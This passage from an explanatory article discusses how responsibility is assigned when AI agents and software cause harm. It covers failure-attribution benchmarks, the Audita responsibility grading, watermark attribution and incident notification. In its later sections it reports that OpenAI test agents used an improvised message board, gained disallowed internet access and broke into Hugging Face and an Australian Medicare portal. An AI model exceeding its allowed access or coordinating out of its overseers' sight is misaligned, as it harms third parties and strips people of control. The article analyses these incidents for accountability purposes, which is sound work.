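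Few firms need this much. To investigate the second $180 payment, an auditor would need the entries from both companies, the version of the job's code that ran that night and an hour with the developer. The auditor wouldn't need training data, because no model was involved.

### Software that looks for the faulty step

Reading long agent runs by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate the search for the fault. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the target as the earliest step whose error causes the task to fail. Step accuracy is the share of failed runs in which a method finds exactly that step. Agent accuracy is easier to achieve because the method only has to pick a step by the right agent.

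Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs, formalised the task of finding the agent and step responsible for a failure in 2025. Du and Chen report that the best methods at the time found the right agent in 53.5% of runs and the right step in 14.2%. Methods have since become somewhat better at finding the step. As a baseline for more elaborate methods, *DeFA* (2026) had a model check the same runs one step at a time. This simple method found the exact step in 22% to 27% of runs, depending on the model, and came within three steps in about 60%. It named the right agent in 41% to 47%.

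A tool with 27% step accuracy identifies the wrong step in almost three out of four failures. Engineers can still use it to decide where to start reading, but nobody should lose a job or a contract because of its output.

Part of the difficulty comes from the labels, because people had to decide afterwards what caused each failure. A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, avoids this. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's creators inserted one error into each of a set of successful runs and kept the 12,326 cases in which the run then failed. The cause is therefore known, although real failures are often messier than one planted mistake. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead allows for several faulty steps per run, and asks the model to explain each one and say what should have happened.

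None of these methods would have found the cause of the refund incident, because they analyze agents' transcripts and the nightly job does not appear in the agent's transcript. If the firm had used them to look for the faulty step in that run, any step they identified would have been the wrong one.

### Degrees of responsibility

Audita, the recording system by Du and Chen, also calculates who was responsible. It first discards actions whose effects never reached the outcome. It then looks for the smallest set of actions X* that would have had to be different to prevent the harm, with a set of other events W* held as they actually were. Each action in X* gets the grade

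ρ = 1 ÷ (|X*| + |W*|)

where |X*| and |W*| are the numbers of items in the two sets. If stopping the nightly job alone would have prevented the overpayment, X* has one member, W* is empty and the job's grade is 1. Suppose instead that the job and a second clerk had each sent a duplicate that night. Stopping only one of them would still have left the customer overpaid, so X* contains both and each gets ½. The grades measure involvement and are not shares of the blame, so they needn't add up to 1.

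Dana and the agent also get a grade of 1 by this measure, because without the first refund there would have been nothing to resubmit. Audita therefore reports four findings separately, following the law of negligence: whether someone had a duty, whether they breached it, whether the breach made a difference, and what harm resulted. Dana and the agent were involved but breached no duty.

In tests on groups of agents solving maths problems, Audita's error in assigning responsibility was 0.159, compared with 0.589 for a language model acting as judge. Du and Chen calculated the correct answers using the same theory of responsibility that Audita applies, so the result shows that Audita applies the theory well. It is weaker evidence that a court or a manager would agree with Audita's assignments.

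Du and Chen also simulated 300 accidents in which nobody was at fault. Audita assigned no blame in any of them, but the language-model judges named a culprit every time, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. This is worrying for anyone who hands logs to a chatbot, though the judges were older open models and newer ones may answer "NONE" more often.

Audita's verdicts also depend heavily on the duties someone has written down. When Du and Chen kept the facts the same and changed only the standard of conduct, the finding of fault changed in 69.8% of cases. Audita needs access to every message between the participants, and its answers are exact only if the firm can rerun the same models under identical conditions, which most firms that rent a model from a supplier can't do.

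### When only the text is left

Sometimes the logs are gone and the firm has only the text the agents wrote. Nian and colleagues describe a method that can help if it was set up beforehand. As each agent writes, the method slightly shifts the agent's word choices in a pattern that depends on a secret key. An auditor with the keys can later look for these patterns and work out which agent wrote which passage.

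In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent. When the researchers removed all the agents' identities, its accuracy at the level of agents was only 21.5% to 24.5%. The two figures measure slightly different things, but the drop is large. Picking an agent at random would be right 17% to 25% of the time. Other methods scored only 0% to 4%, so the test may be harder than the comparison with chance implies, but an auditor couldn't base a finding on attributions that are wrong about three times out of four.

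The method doesn't work on text that an agent wrote before the firm adopted it. It also can't repair an altered log or show whether anyone approved an action. At most, it might identify which of several agents drafted a misleading email to the customer.

### Causal, organisational and legal responsibility

"Who was responsible?" can mean three different things, and people often argue because they are answering different ones. Amazon and the *Financial Times* largely did so over Kiro. For the second $180, the answers are:

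| Kind | What it asks | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | What produced the outcome? | A late confirmation, a program that recorded it as a failure, and a job that resubmitted without a key |
| Organisational | Whose work was it to prevent this, and who must fix it? | The owners of the billing program and the nightly job, and whoever wrote a refund rule that ignored resubmissions |
| Legal | Who must pay, repay or face a penalty? | The firm answers for its own error, and the customer will usually have to return the extra money |

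Only people and organisations can be responsible in the last two senses, and they can be responsible in one sense but not another. If the developer who wrote the job has left, the current owner has to fix the developer's mistake. The customer may legally owe $180 without having done anything wrong, although the rules on mistaken payments vary and sometimes protect people who have spent the money in good faith.

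The Hugging Face case shows how much the three can differ. No one disputes that OpenAI's agents caused the intrusion. Schneier on Security asks why OpenAI doesn't face charges under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and compares the case with the Morris worm, a 1988 experiment that also got out of control. But the worm's author meant it to enter other people's computers, and courts held that this intent was enough to convict him, even though he had not meant to do damage. OpenAI says its staff didn't intend any intrusion. That may make a criminal case difficult, but it doesn't answer the organisational question of whether OpenAI should have contained the agents better.

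### Why each system needs a named owner

OpenAI's account suggests that warnings reached people who could not see their importance. In late May, one team saw an agent using the improvised message board and getting disallowed internet access. On 27 June, an alert led responders to the same kind of activity, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The leaders handling a more serious incident on 5 July did not grasp what the message board meant. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents began breaking into Hugging Face within days.

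If one person had been responsible for the test environment, they might have connected these signs. That is easier to see in hindsight, and a busy owner could have missed them too. But when nobody owns a system, each team can reasonably assume that a strange event is someone else's problem.

For Dana's firm, an owner is a named person who has a deputy, can read the system's records and has the authority to switch it off. Naming only "the payments team" is not enough if something goes wrong at 11:30 at night. The firm needs to update the name when people leave and record who held the role on each date, because an investigation may concern something that happened a year ago. When the system fails, the owner has to answer questions and get the fault fixed, but isn't automatically to blame.

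The firm also needs an owner for the whole refund process. The owner of the billing program could say that it correctly reported a missing confirmation, and the owner of the nightly job could say that it correctly resubmitted a payment marked as failed. Both programs worked as designed, and the customer still got the money twice. Only someone responsible for the whole process has a reason to ask whether "failed" means the same thing in both programs.

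### Telling the people affected

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent with a task of researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in parliament:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
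| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach after reviewing past agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and other central bodies have heard about it |

The government waited 83 days for the email, including at least 29 after OpenAI had documented the breach. OpenAI sent the email to an address meant for security tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The government was responsible for some of the delay after that.

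OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records or personal information, and the government says the data was not particularly sensitive. But the government depended on OpenAI to know this, and *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (ABC News, 2026) reports that it was not confident it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI's technical briefing on 22 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and why Australia's security agencies had missed the breach. He dated the breach to 18 July, a month later than the tabled documents do, so the two sides may still have lacked a common timeline when the news came out.

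OpenAI could have sent a short notice in August to a named security official, said what it didn't yet know, and followed up with the details. An early notice may contain mistakes, but it lets the recipient close the security hole and save its own logs before they expire.

Dana's firm can do the same on a smaller scale. It should write to the customer with the amounts and times of both payments, say that the second was the firm's mistake, and give a reference number and the name of someone who can review an objection. It should ask for the $180 back before taking it, and give the customer time to repay. The firm should also tell the payment company that its confirmations are sometimes late, and write separately to any other customers who were paid twice. It should tell Dana the result too, preferably before a colleague repeats the rumour that the agent was to blame.
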